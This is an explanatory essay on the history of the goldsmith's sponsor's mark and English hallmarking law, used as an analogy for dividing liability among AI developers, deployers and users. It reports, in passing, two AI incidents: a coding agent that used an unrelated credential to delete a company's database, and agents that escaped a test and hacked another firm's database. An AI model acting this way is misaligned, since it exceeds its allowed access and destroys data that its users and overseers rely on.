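# The sponsor's mark in English hallmarking and the liability of AI developers

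## What is a sponsor's mark, and what has it to do with AI models?

A sponsor's mark is a small stamp, usually a set of initials inside a shield, that identifies the person or firm that sent an article of gold, silver, platinum or palladium for official testing in the United Kingdom. It is part of the hallmark, along with marks that show how pure the metal is and where it was tested. English law has required goldsmiths to strike a personal mark since 1363, when an ordinance of Edward III introduced one to identify the goldsmith responsible for each piece, according to London Assay Office's *History of Hallmarking*. For most of the time since, people have called it the maker's mark, which is misleading because its owner need not have made the piece.

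It is similarly hard to say who made an AI product. One company trains a model, another builds a product around it, and a customer uses that product, so when something goes wrong, each can blame the others. Goldsmiths also divided work among several parties for centuries, under a law that required a name on the finished article. Whether such a requirement could help with AI depends on what exactly the sponsor's mark did.

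### The parts of a hallmark

A British hallmark has three compulsory parts, which Edinburgh Assay Office, in *What is a Hallmark?*, sums up as who, what and where.

The sponsor's mark identifies an article's sponsor, who is normally the maker, though *Hallmarking*, by Bath and North East Somerset Council, also lists wholesalers, retailers and importers. The Hallmarking Act 1973 allows for all of them, since its section on *Sponsors' marks* describes the mark as "indicative of the manufacturer or sponsor". According to *A Field Guide to Hallmarking*, by the Goldsmiths' Company (the old London guild that owns the London assay office), the mark has two to five letters, and two fonts and 45 shield shapes distinguish silversmiths who share the same initials.

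The fineness mark gives the share of precious metal in parts per thousand. A stamp of 925 on silver means sterling and guarantees that at least 925 parts per thousand of the alloy are silver. The shape around the number identifies the metal, which helps buyers tell apart similar-looking metals such as silver and platinum. The assay office mark shows where the article was tested. A leopard's head stands for London, an anchor for Birmingham, a rose for Sheffield and a castle for Edinburgh, so a buyer who doubts the number knows which office's test to question. Sponsors can also ask for optional marks, such as a letter for the year.

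A hallmark does not show whether a teapot pours well, who designed it or where it came from. The British Hallmarking Council (2025), which regulates hallmarking, states in *Dealer's Notice A* that a UK hallmark "is not proof of origin or place of manufacture".

Buyers need the test because they cannot test the metal themselves. Goldsmiths rarely use pure precious metal. They mix it with cheaper metals for strength, durability or colour, and the Assay Offices of Great Britain warn in *Hallmarking Guidance Notes* (2022) that neither sight nor touch can detect how much precious metal a piece contains. Suppose two spoons weigh 100 grams each, one of sterling (925) silver and the other of 800 silver. The first contains 92.5 grams of silver and the second contains 80. A buyer who pays the sterling price for the second spoon gets 12.5 grams less silver than they paid for and will probably never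 find out. Assay offices used to scrape off a little metal to test in a laboratory. Now they mostly use X-ray fluorescence, which measures the metal's composition from the X-rays it gives off and usually leaves the piece intact.

The London Assay Office points out that silver plate was portable money as well as ornament. For a medieval customer in Cheapside, the street of the London goldsmiths, a spoon below standard was therefore close to bad coin.

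### The people in a goldsmith's trade

Most goldsmiths started as apprentices. A family bound a child to a master for a set term, sometimes paying the master a premium. The apprenticeship registers described in The Goldsmiths' Company's *Library Holdings* give the names and terms. A law of 1531 made seven years the standard term, although the collectors' association ASCAS has found apprentices who served eight. A journeyman had finished his training and worked for wages in someone else's shop. A master ran his own shop and put his own mark on what left it.

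Paul de Lamerie, the most famous English goldsmith of the eighteenth century, passed through all of these stages. He completed his apprenticeship in 1712, worked as a journeyman for his old master, and recorded his own mark in 1713 (Alcorn, *Beyond the Maker's Mark*, 2006). He later took thirteen apprentices.

Much of the work was done outside the master's shop. An outworker was an independent craftsman who made parts, or whole pieces, to another firm's order. A retailer sold to the public and might not own a workshop. Alcorn cites a 1747 guide to the London trades that describes some goldsmiths as only retailers, some as only makers, and others as both. The business that George Wickes established in 1735 bought its regular stock from long-standing suppliers and ordered one-off pieces from a network of subcontractors. Such outsourcing was already old. The V&A's *Ooh, Shiny* describes silversmiths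 as relying on it for centuries, long before factories, and The Silver Society's *how the trade worked* notes that small workshops of the sixteenth century operated in essentially the same way as the large manufacturers of the nineteenth.

The initials on a piece of old silver don't reliably show who made it. The Metropolitan Museum of Art describes the maker's mark as the initials of the maker or of the person who owned and ran the workshop. Alcorn goes further and prefers the term "sponsor's mark" even for de Lamerie. Nobody knows how much of the silver bearing his mark he designed or made himself, how much others made under his supervision, and how much he bought ready-made.

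### Developers and deployers

In AI, the firm at the start of the chain is the developer, which trains a model and releases it. A deployer uses that model in its own product or business, and can obtain it in two quite different ways.

Many deployers use the model over the internet. The deployer's software sends a request to computers that the developer controls, the model runs there, and the answer comes back. The developer keeps the only copy of the model and can watch for misuse, change the model overnight or cut a customer off.

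Other deployers download the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further so that it behaves differently, and can remove its safeguards in the process. The developer may never learn that these deployers exist. The nearest equivalent in the silver trade is a shop that buys finished plate and reworks it before selling it.

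An incident from late April 2026 shows how several firms can be involved when an AI model causes a loss. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, recounts how a coding agent, a program that carries out programming tasks with little supervision, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Cursor supplied the agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent ran into a problem with its login credentials, found a key to PocketOS's cloud provider in an unrelated file, and used it to erase the storage volume that held the database. All three firms arguably contributed, since Anthropic trained the model, Cursor turned it into a product, and PocketOS ran the product on a system where it could access such a key.

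### Four ways of being liable

Lawyers would approach a case like this with a few concepts that are much older than computers. The first two concern what a victim has to prove.

A negligence claim requires proof that someone failed to take reasonable care. If a driver looks down at a phone and hits a cyclist, the cyclist can recover damages by showing that a careful driver would have been watching the road. If the driver was careful, the claim fails and the cyclist bears the loss.

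Strict liability removes that question. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many jurisdictions is liable for anyone the animal hurts, even after taking precautions. The difference matters for AI because careful developers may still release agents that do damage. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

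The other two concepts apply when several parties may have to pay. Suppose two careless drivers collide and injure a pedestrian, causing losses of £10,000, and a court finds each driver half to blame. Under joint and several liability, the pedestrian can collect the full £10,000 from either driver. The driver who pays can then claim £5,000 from the other, but bears that loss if the other is bankrupt. Without the rule, the pedestrian would bear it and recover only £5,000.

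An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover another's liability. It moves the cost between the people who agreed to it but doesn't change the victim's rights. For example, a couple hiring a village hall for a wedding might agree to reimburse the owner for any claim by an injured guest. The guest, who signed nothing, can still sue the owner. The owner can then seek reimbursement from the couple, but will recover only what they can afford to pay.

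### The American dispute of autumn 2026

On 15 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told the House Financial Services Committee that the best guarantee of AI safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Bracken (2026), in *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, reports that he accused AI companies of wanting an exemption from liability and urged Congress to refuse it.

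The accusation was only partly fair. Days earlier Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published an essay calling for slower AI development. The waiver he requested in it was narrow, covering certain kinds of conversation about safety. OpenAI, however, had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms from AI.

Bessent returned to the subject a week later, refusing to let the government become a "liability shield" and insisting that humans, rather than AI, bear the responsibility (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). As an example, he cited an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked into the database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and he called it the "responsibility of the OpenAI management".

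Bessent had picked an easy case. OpenAI had built the agents and was running them, so there was no second firm to share the blame. The PocketOS case is harder because Anthropic created the model and Cursor created the agent, so a rule that "creators" must pay leaves it unclear which of them Bessent meant.

Eastland (2026), in the October Bloomberg report *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who must pay for damage by a rogue agent or how careful a developer has to be. Eastland also noted that the facts make responsibility hard to assign, because both the developer and the user shape what a model does. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that it remained "unsettled" whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for their instructions.

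There may even be cases in which nobody is liable. Stanciuc (2026), summarizing the Bloomberg report in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, explains that the main US law against hacking requires proof of intent. Intent is hard to establish when an agent acts without instructions. The summary also quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, on the possibility that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody liable. Weil (2026) proposes three changes to the law in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*. Members of Congress have drafted their own changes, including a Senate bill that would cover both developers and operators of agents that hack, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. In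 December, Rossini (2026) found in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps remained, especially for the developers of models.

### Identifying, certifying and imposing liability

A mark can serve several purposes, and a proposal for an AI hallmark may serve a different one than it appears to.

For a car on a British road, identification, inspection and liability are separate. The number plate can be used to trace the registered keeper, who may not have been driving when an accident happened. The MOT certificate records that the car passed a roadworthiness test on a certain day, regardless of who owned it. Neither makes anyone pay an injured cyclist. The law of negligence places that obligation on a careless driver, even if the number plate is illegible.

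The marks on a piece of silver are easy to confuse because they are stamped side by side, but they do different jobs. The sponsor's mark identifies a person, the fineness mark certifies the quality of the metal, and the assay office mark identifies the office that certified it. There is no mark for liability, which exists only where a statute, a court or a contract attaches consequences to the name or to a false description. Those consequences can change while the marks stay the same.

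For AI models, too, the jobs can be separate. A published safety evaluation can certify something about a model without committing anyone to pay if the model later does harm. Bessent wanted liability but did not propose a mark. At PocketOS a mark would have added little, because Anthropic and Cursor were already known to be involved, but there was no rule for dividing the loss. With downloaded weights, the victim may not even know which developer to sue if a deployer fine-tunes a model and releases it under a new name.

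## What did the medieval mark make a goldsmith answer for?

English law built up the goldsmith's liability between 1300 and 1477. Under the early acts, the penalty for bad metal went to the King. Later acts offered a share to whoever complained, which gave cheated buyers a reason to come forward. Under all of these acts, the goldsmith answered for little beyond the metal and the marks on it.

### The leopard's head

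The Crown supervised goldsmiths before it required any marks. In 1238 Henry III told the mayor and aldermen of London to choose six of the city's more discreet goldsmiths to oversee the rest. *Old English Plate* (Cripps, 1899) explains that the six had to stop anyone from using silver worse than the King's coin, or from working in secret rather than on the public street.

An act of 1300 (28 Edw. I c. 20) added what was apparently the first official mark. Silver had to be at least as fine as sterling, and no silver vessel could leave its maker's hands until the wardens, the officers of the goldsmiths' craft, had assayed it and struck it with a leopard's head. Gold had to reach the "touch of Paris" (19.2 carats, or 800 parts per thousand), and the wardens went from shop to shop to test it. The goldsmith struck no mark of his own. The King took any bad gold the wardens found. A convicted goldsmith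 faced prison and a ransom, a payment to the King of whatever size the King chose, while the buyer got nothing.

*Gold and Silver Wares* (1677), a handbook for buyers of plate signed by W. B., prints the full text. A customer could ask for silver finer than sterling, but no goldsmith could work anything worse. A goldsmith therefore could not make a cheap cup of 850 silver even for a customer who knowingly wanted one, and the customer's consent was no defence. Goldsmiths who already held jewels of base gold had to sell them as fast as they could, and if they later bought such pieces back, they could only rework them. Parliament evidently cared more about clearing base gold out of the shops than about protecting the people who bought the remaining stock.

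The wardens' powers grew in 1327, when Edward III granted the London goldsmiths a charter. The charter described goldsmiths in obscure streets who set coloured glass in place of gems and sold over-alloyed silver to people who could not judge it, and cutlers who covered tin with silver so skilfully that nobody could tell. The goldsmiths could now elect skilled members to look for such frauds and punish them, with the mayor's help if necessary. But once a bad spoon had left the workshop, these searchers still had no reliable way to trace it back there.

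### The personal mark of 1363

The act of 1363 (37 Edw. III c. 7) required every master goldsmith, in London or elsewhere, to have his own mark, and the surveyors whom the King appointed to inspect goldsmiths' work had to know it. After the surveyors had assayed a piece and struck the King's mark on it, the goldsmith added his own mark, "for which he will answer".

The act did not specify whom the goldsmith would answer to, but its penalty clause gives a good indication. A goldsmith whose metal was found in default forfeited its value to the King. The buyer received no share of that money and no new right to sue. So in practice, a goldsmith in 1363 answered to the surveyors and the Crown.

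The goldsmith added his mark last, after a piece had passed the assay, so the mark became useful when a piece that had passed later turned out to be bad. The surveyors hardly needed it to catch a goldsmith whose piece failed, since they had the piece and presumably its maker in front of them. But a goldsmith might have added too much solder after the test, the tested part might have been better than the rest, or someone might have forged the King's mark. In any of these cases, a surveyor who came across the piece years later would know which goldsmith to go to. By adding his mark last, the goldsmith also identified himself with the piece in the state in which he was about to sell it.

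Only masters had marks, although journeymen and outworkers did much of the work. The act also set rules unrelated to tracing anyone. A goldsmith could charge no more than eighteen pence a pound for making plain silver vessels, the same rate as in Paris. Silversmiths could not gild, and gilders could not work in silver.

### Double value for the complainant

A short-lived ordinance from the Westminster parliament of spring 1379, recorded in the Rolls of Parliament, went further. It required every goldsmith to put his mark on his vessels. If a vessel was not as good as sterling, he owed the complainant double its value and faced prison and a fine.

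Suppose a buyer had her silver bowl tested and found it below standard. Under the act of 1363 she could report the goldsmith, but the King would take the money. Under the ordinance she could collect twice the bowl's value, far more than she had lost.

The ordinance took effect as a trial, to last until the next parliament, which met in January 1380, and there is little sign that anyone renewed it. W. B. set out to print all the statutes then in force and skipped from 1363 to 1423. Isaac Newton, who ran the Royal Mint in the early eighteenth century, left the same gap in his summary of the goldsmiths' laws, which the Newton Project has published. There is also no record of a buyer collecting under the ordinance in the few months it certainly lasted.

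An act of 1423 (2 Hen. VI c. 14) brought back the penalty of double value and set different rules for different places. In London, nobody could put silver harness on sale until it carried both the leopard's head and the workman's mark. Harness meant various silver fittings, and W. B. argued that it included sword hilts and buckles. Seven other towns (York, Newcastle, Lincoln, Norwich, Bristol, Salisbury and Coventry) were to have official marks of their own. Elsewhere in England, where there was no local office, a goldsmith had to use silver as fine as sterling and strike his own mark on the piece before offering it for sale.

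In those other places the goldsmith's personal mark was the only one on the silver. A goldsmith in a small market town tested his own silver, or trusted his supplier, and then stamped it with his initials or device. If someone later found it below standard, he owed double its value. The penalty was the same in London, but there an official mark accompanied the goldsmith's own. The country goldsmith's mark was the buyer's only assurance of quality and the searcher's only clue to who was responsible.

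The act divided the double value between the King and "the party", and Newton's summary gives half to the King. Justices of the peace, mayors and bailiffs could hear cases begun by written bill, by plaint or in other ways, so a complainant did not have to persuade the guild to act against one of its own members. Official keepers of the mark faced the same double penalty for passing bad silver.

On its face, the act imposed strict liability. A goldsmith was answerable for silver less fine than sterling, even without proof that he knew about the bad metal or had been careless. However, local justices had some discretion in carrying out the act and may have been more lenient with an honest man who had a bad batch than with a known cheat.

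The act of 1477 (17 Edw. IV c. 1) changed the goldsmith's position less. He still needed both marks before selling silver in London and still risked a penalty of double the plate's value. The standard for gold fell to 18 carats, and the Goldsmiths' Company became liable for its marking official's wrongdoing. According to the London Assay Office, which dates these changes to 1478, that liability led the Company to employ a regular assayer at Goldsmiths' Hall, who tested work each week under supervision. London goldsmiths now had a permanent office to take their silver to, and their silver now also carried a letter for the year. According to Newton's notes, Parliament returned the penalty to the plate's single value in 1576.

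### What the goldsmith did not answer for

These laws covered only the fineness of the silver and its marks. If a properly marked cup of good sterling leaked at the seam, or its handle came off and spilled hot wine on a guest, the goldsmith owed nothing under any of the acts. He owed the same double value for a beautiful cup of 850 silver as for an ugly one of the same weight.

Even the minor provisions covered what an article was made of, not whether it was well designed or safe to use. The act of 1300 banned false stones in gold, and the 1423 act allowed for the solder a piece needed, so a goldsmith who used far too much could be penalised.

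The difference matters most where bad metal could injure someone. Silver rarely did, but pewter, a cheaper alloy of tin, could. Richardson (2008), in *Brand Names Before the Industrial Revolution*, describes how pewterers could add lead to the alloy, which then leached into food and drink and poisoned people. London's pewterers adopted rules against lead vessels in 1348. A first offender lost the material, a second offence brought further punishment at the discretion of the mayor and alderman, and a third meant leaving the guild permanently. None of these penalties depended on whether anyone had fallen ill, and none of the money went to affected families. Like the goldsmiths' laws, the rules were meant to keep bad metal off the market.

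A buyer who had suffered some other kind of loss had to sue in the ordinary courts. Richardson explains that judges applied the rule of *caveat emptor*, "let the buyer beware", and that English courts would not enforce even warranties, because the common law treated them as deceptive.

### How often did the searchers need to succeed?

The double penalty looks severe enough to deter cheating even if searchers caught few offenders. Suppose a goldsmith sells a 20-ounce cup as sterling but makes it at 850 instead of 925. The cup should contain 18.5 ounces of fine silver but contains only 17, so he saves 1.5 ounces. If the searchers catch him, he pays double the value of the silver the cup should have contained, or 37 ounces. He breaks even if they catch about 4% of such cups (1.5 divided by 37), and above that rate he would do better to use sterling.

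The goldsmith's incentive to cheat depends on how far below the standard he goes and whether he forfeits single value, as in 1363, or double. The size of the cup does not affect this incentive, because the saving and the penalty both grow in proportion to it.

| Fineness of the cup | Silver saved on 20 ounces | Break-even detection, single value | Break-even detection, double value |
|---|---|---|---|
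| 915 | 0.2 oz | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 900 | 0.5 oz | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| 850 | 1.5 oz | 8.1% | 4.1% |
| 800 | 2.5 oz | 13.5% | 6.8% |

The single-value column is based on reading the 1363 phrase "the value of the metal found in default" as the value of all the metal in the cup. The phrase could also mean the value of only the missing silver. The goldsmith would then repay just the 1.5 ounces he had saved, and cheating would be profitable unless the surveyors caught every cup. That penalty would have deterred almost nobody, which is a reason to prefer the wider reading, though not a conclusive one.

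The table also shows a weakness in a flat multiple. A goldsmith whose cup comes out at 915 has gained a fifth of an ounce, perhaps by accident, and risks 37 ounces for it. Newton's notes include a draft scheme, still very harsh, that would have graded the punishment by the size of the error. Plate that was half a pennyweight in the pound too poor (about 2 parts per thousand) would be forfeit, and if it was a full pennyweight too poor, the maker would lose his right to trade.

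The calculation treats each cup separately, but a workshop sold many. With a 4% chance of detection per cup, a goldsmith who sold 50 bad cups in a year would have had about an 87% chance of getting caught at least once, and the searchers might then have looked through the rest of his stock. The calculation also omits prison and the loss of customers, both of which would have made cheating less attractive. It also assumes that a goldsmith who got caught paid the full fine. A poor man might not have had 37 ounces of silver, and a well-connected one might have talked the wardens into a smaller fine.

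Buyers also had to decide whether to complain. Under the 1423 act, a buyer who had lost only 1.5 ounces of silver on the 850 cup could hope for 18.5, half of the 37. A reward that large should have encouraged owners to test their silver, but an owner first had to suspect the cup, and few people would pay for an assay of one that seemed good.

### Searches, fines and false marks

So the law's effect depended heavily on the searchers. Richardson describes searchers from the goldsmiths' guilds looking around members' shops for piles of base metal and testing suspicious pieces on a touchstone, a fine-grained black stone. They rubbed the metal on it and compared the streak with streaks from alloys of known fineness. Many guilds also banned work after dark, when frauds were easier to hide. Guilds typically confiscated a first offender's goods and fined him for a second offence. After a third they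 expelled him, and he lost his business, his friends and any help the guild might have given him in hard times.

A London case from 1376 ended more leniently. According to Cripps, Peter Randolfe, who worked in latten, a brass-like metal, had tried to sell two bands of mixed silver for the rims of drinking bowls. When questioned, he promised not to interfere with the goldsmiths' trade again. Cripps mentions no compensation for a buyer, and the promise served to keep an outsider out of the trade at least as much as to protect the public.

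Montpellier, in the south of France, had a more thorough system. From 1355 every master silversmith there put his own mark on his pieces and took them to the warden, who scraped a little silver from each before adding the town's mark. The warden kept each man's scrapings in a separate box and assayed them once or twice a year. If the silver was below standard, the consuls who governed the town ordered a second test and then handed the offender over to justice. These tests would have made regular cheating hard to hide. Yet in 1427, after a public outcry, the consuls seized work from several of the leading silversmiths and found it fraudulent. The silversmiths argued that the old rules no longer applied to small pieces, but they lost and each paid ten marks (about 80 ounces) of silver.

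The weakness at Montpellier was probably that some work never went through the box. The silversmiths asked to be excused from marking girdles and small articles, and the town answered with stricter rules. England had the same problem. When every piece goes to an honest assayer, bad silver is unlikely to reach a customer, so a dishonest goldsmith has to avoid the assay or forge the mark. The searchers therefore have to find silver with no mark or a false one.

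The London wardens inspected their own area regularly, but travel was difficult and they rarely checked on country goldsmiths. A royal charter to the Goldsmiths' Company in 1504 complained that people in various parts of the kingdom sold substandard gold and silver without fear of punishment, because proper searches seldom took place outside the capital. Country goldsmiths in 1423, whose silver carried only their own mark, were therefore also the least likely to be searched.

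W. B. found much the same problem in the 1670s and called the wardens' efforts "a weak remedy". He was a heated witness, whose table of contents compares making and selling bad plate to rebellion and witchcraft. But he knew the trade, and his preface gives a believable account of how honest goldsmiths went wrong. Their neighbours drew away customers with cheap silver that was secretly poor, and some honest goldsmiths copied them to stay in business. He thought small fines only encouraged the cheats, and he listed the pillory among the punishments for the trade's offenders.

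In his handbook, W. B. promised to show buyers how to recover their losses. He included model indictments, advice on securing evidence, and a reminder that the wardens had a duty to help people whom a goldsmith had deceived. Yet he also proposed a new law to enable "the party grieved" to get recompense, which suggests that the old route did not work well. His complaints show that a statutory right to compensation could still be hard to use two and a half centuries after the act of 1423, though they cannot show how the act worked when it was new.

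Forgery was also a lasting problem. W. B. described a penalty for counterfeiting either the Company's marks or a worker's. In 1739 Parliament ordered goldsmiths to destroy their old marks and register new ones, partly to help detect fakes, and in 1757 it made counterfeiting hallmarks punishable by death. The London Assay Office believes that officials changed some marks in 1822 without announcing it, hoping to catch forgers who kept using the old designs. A forged personal mark could lead the searchers to an innocent goldsmith.

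### Whom did the mark serve?

Lawyers trace the modern trade mark to two older kinds of mark. Merchants marked goods so that they could claim them after a shipwreck or a robbery. Craftsmen were often compelled by a statute or a guild to mark their work, so that officials could trace bad pieces to the guilty man and punish him heavily. The craftsmen's marks also helped guilds find and confiscate outsiders' goods where the guilds held a monopoly. On this account, the goldsmith's mark was a burden on its owner and was read mainly by officials.

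Richardson considers the buyer's position and is more pessimistic about what medieval law could do. Lawsuits were slow and expensive, a buyer usually had to sue in the seller's home town, and claims about quality were hard to prove. Most people bought from travelling merchants or at fairs and did not know who had made their goods. English law did not protect trade marks until the 1700s, so a manufacturer could not rely on a mark to establish his reputation either. Richardson argues that buyers could instead rely on features that they could see or hear and that counterfeiters could not cheaply copy. Cloth from a particular town had a distinctive colour or width, and good pewter rang at a particular pitch. The guild whose members made the goods inspected them closely so that buyers would associate those features with quality.

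This works well for cloth but poorly for silver. A town could weave its cloth to a distinctive width, but a goldsmith had no way to make 925 silver look different from 850. Richardson himself notes that detecting adulterated precious metal took experts with the right tools. That probably explains why Parliament kept returning to goldsmiths' marks over these two centuries, and why the marks were compulsory.

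Richardson's claim that buyers had little recourse also needs an exception for silver. From 1423 a buyer with a bad piece could complain to a justice of the peace and claim a share of double its value, without having to prove a warranty or the goldsmith's intent. It is much less certain that many did. Officials started the cases in Cripps from Randolfe's London and from Montpellier, which ended in a promise or a fine, and W. B. was still asking Parliament for a better remedy in 1677. A searcher could use the mark to find the goldsmith, provided that the wardens kept a record of whose mark it was, but a buyer who saw it on a cup in a country market might not have known whose it was.

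## Did a master answer for work made by other hands?

A common claim about English silver is that a master goldsmith was liable for everything that left his workshop, whoever had made it. The claim is probably right about the fineness of the metal. The statutes covered silver that a goldsmith had ordered as well as silver he had made, and they penalised him for selling bad silver. But the evidence is mostly the wording of the acts and a few prosecutions. The best proof would be a case in which a master blamed a journeyman for bad silver and still had to pay, and no such case is well known.

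### Making, ordering and selling

Under an act of 1300, which predates the goldsmith's mark, no goldsmith could "make or cause to be made" anything of gold or silver below the standard, according to the translation quoted in the Goldsmiths' Company's *History of the Company*. A master who gave a journeyman silver and told him to make a cup had caused it to be made. Parliament used nearly the same words in 1700, when it set up assaying in York, Exeter, Bristol, Chester and Norwich. According to British History Online's text of *An Act for appointing Wardens and Assay Masters for assaying Wrought Plate*, a goldsmith in those cities who made substandard silver, or caused someone else to make it, forfeited the silver or its value, half to the King and half to whoever sued.

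A goldsmith could also be liable as a seller. The act of 1576, which W. B. reprinted in *Gold and Silver Wares*, forbade the sale or exchange of silver below 925 parts per thousand and made no exception for silver from another workshop. A shopkeeper who bought a substandard spoon from a supplier and resold it broke the act, even if he made no silver himself.

The acts were less consistent about whose mark a piece should carry. The act of 1363 required the master's mark, and the act of 1423 the workman's. The act of 1700 called it the worker's mark and required it "to denote the Maker", but the oath it required of every assayer refers to the mark of "the Maker or Owners". The drafters evidently knew that the person who brought silver for testing might own it without having made it, and they accepted the mark of either.

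Goldsmiths had also come to strike their marks earlier in the process. In 1363 a goldsmith added his mark after the test. According to an unsigned *History of Goldsmith's Company*, by 1478 he had to strike it before taking the piece to Goldsmiths' Hall. From then on, the mark identified who had submitted the piece to the assayer, as a sponsor's mark does today. The goldsmith also now put his name to the metal before any official had checked it.

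### Journeymen and apprentices

Journeymen and apprentices had no marks of their own, so silver from a master's shop carried the master's mark. W. B. had no doubt that the law treated it as the master's work. He thought a shopkeeper who gave out metal to servants or workmen was practising the goldsmith's trade as much as a man who hammered it himself. He also advised buyers that a sale by the offender's wife or servant was good evidence against the offender.

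W. B. wanted the law to catch as many cheats as possible, so he may have read it broadly. But lawyers of the time wrote charges in similar terms. A model indictment in his handbook, from 1676, accused a goldsmith near London of having made silverware and caused it to be made. The silver in the 60 girdle buckles and eight shoe buckles at issue was worth eighteen pence an ounce less than sterling, which was then worth about five shillings an ounce. However, the indictment went on to charge the goldsmith with making these buckles himself, so the court did not have to decide whether he was liable for a journeyman's work.

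A master had his best chance of catching bad metal in his own workshop, where he could watch the work and weigh the finished piece against the silver he had given out. Weighing would not expose a journeyman who kept some of the silver and made up the weight with solder or copper. The master needed a touchstone to detect that, and W. B. advised filing the silver before rubbing it on the stone, presumably because the surface could be finer than the metal underneath.

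The ordinary courts had their own rule about apprentices, and one of the leading cases involved Paul de Lamerie. In 1722 a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to de Lamerie's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones. Alcorn recounts the case for its ruling that the boy had a better claim to the jewel than de Lamerie did. The printed report, *Armory v Delamirie*, also records a ruling that the boy could sue de Lamerie because a master answers for his apprentice's neglect. De Lamerie was liable because the apprentice worked for him, and he would have been equally liable if he had never registered a mark.

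### Outworkers

The best evidence about outworkers comes from the account books of the London business that George Wickes founded in 1735. They reached the Victoria and Albert Museum in 1952. Clifford explains in *Parker & Wakelin's "Gentlemen's Ledger" 1767* that they include separate ledgers for customers and workmen. The workmen's ledgers cover 1747 to 1762 and 1766 to 1816.

John Parker and Edward Wakelin took the business over in 1760. Parker had been Wickes's apprentice, and Wakelin had been his main supplier for most of the previous two decades. According to a review of Clifford's *Silver in London: The Parker and Wakelin Partnership 1760-1776* (2006), their partnership agreement made clear that the business was retailing rather than manufacturing. Its 250 customers included the Prince of Wales, and much of what they bought came from other people's workshops.

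One of those workshops belonged to Aldridge and Woodnorth, who supplied more than 3,000 ounces of silver in 1766 from their own premises in George Street. A delivery that April included an inkstand, a set of vases, three scallop shells and three dish crosses (stands that kept hot dishes off the table). The review gives their labour charge for the year as £1,950. That is about 13 shillings an ounce, more than twice the price of the silver, so the figure may include the metal or be a misprint.

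James Ansill and Stephen Gilbert supplied far more. The silver dealer Koopman's *Parker & Wakelin* puts their output at 17,837 ounces in 1767–8 and as much as 29,780 ounces in 1772. Both had come to Wickes's house as servants and then trained as his apprentices, and the ledgers give their address as the firm's street. Neither registered a mark while working for Parker and Wakelin. Every piece needed a registered mark before it could go to the Hall, so their silver presumably went there under the firm's mark.

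If any of the work had been substandard, Parker and Wakelin would have been liable for ordering and selling it. The acts also applied to whoever had made it, so Ansill and Gilbert could have been liable too, even though they had no mark. The mark made the firm easier to find, and the firm's ledgers would then have shown which workman had supplied the piece.

Parker and Wakelin could not have examined everything closely. The 1772 figure comes to about 570 ounces a week, the equivalent of 28 or 29 cups of 20 ounces each. They could weigh a cup and rub it on a touchstone, but a good result at the rim would not prove the handles were good. They probably relied on knowing their suppliers, which was easier with two men who had grown up in the business than with a firm in another street.

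A single piece could also contain the work of several shops. In 1607 the wardens complained that very few workmen could finish a piece of plate without the help of "many & several hands". They set up a workroom in the Hall where anyone hoping to register a mark had to make a test piece alone, but the trade still went on dividing the work. Christopher Hartop's *Art and industry in 18th-century London* describes two similar coffee pots from the 1710s, one with Richard Bayley's mark and the other with Simon Pantin's. Probably neither man made his pot, and the spouts, handle sockets and mouldings most likely came from specialist workshops.

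In January 1677 the Goldsmiths' Company ordered that the workman's mark appear on every part that someone had made separately and soldered on. W. B. explained that a cheat who marked only the body of a cup could claim that somebody else had added the bad handle later. If his mark was on the handle too, he had no such excuse. The rule was meant to stop the person whose mark was on a cup from disowning part of it. It didn't require the names of everyone who had worked on the cup.

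An outworker could not count on his customers to take the blame, since in one prosecution the outworker himself was the defendant. The charge was that in September 1677 he sold six silver sword hilts and some smaller fittings, weighing about 34 ounces in all, whose silver was again eighteen pence an ounce below sterling. Sterling silver of that weight would have been worth about £8 10s, about £2 11s more than what the buyer got. W. B. adds that the man regularly made hilts for cutlers, who fitted them to blades, and that when he ran short of poor silver he debased some of his own. W. B. printed no matching charge against the cutlers. Perhaps nobody could show that they knew about the silver, or perhaps the authorities preferred to prosecute a man they suspected of being a foreigner who had not served an apprenticeship.

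### Immigrants under another man's mark

Silver made by immigrants came closest to modern sponsorship, because the person who struck the mark might have had no part in making it. Many Huguenots, Protestants who had fled France, settled in London in the late seventeenth century. At first they could not easily get their own marks, and some persuaded established goldsmiths to submit the immigrants' silver for hallmarking.

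In 1715 the Company charged de Lamerie and others with submitting plate made by "foreigners" for assay as their own. The word also covered English people who were not freemen. According to the complaint, which Alcorn quotes, they bought the foreigners' plate by private contract so that they could swear it was theirs, then sold it back at the same price once it had passed the assay. De Lamerie was fined £20, about two years' wages for a labourer.

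The Company fined de Lamerie for pretending that the work was his. Nobody alleged that the silver was below standard, and the Company would presumably have fined him even if every piece had been perfect. The case therefore doesn't prove, as is sometimes claimed, that a goldsmith answered for whatever carried his mark. If the metal had turned out to be bad after he sold it back, he would have been in a difficult position, because he had sworn that it was his and then sold it, although it had only passed through his hands. He could have tested the metal himself, but he had little reason to take much trouble over silver he was about to return.

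The rule against passing off outsiders' work may have had an honest purpose. De Lamerie's mark on a bad cup would have led a searcher only to him, and he might have refused to name the maker. But the Company's members also wanted less competition. Hartop quotes a complaint in a letter of 1711 about "necessitous strangers" who worked at "miserable rates". Anthony Nelme, one of the most prosperous English goldsmiths, loudly opposed the newcomers but also employed them in his workshop.

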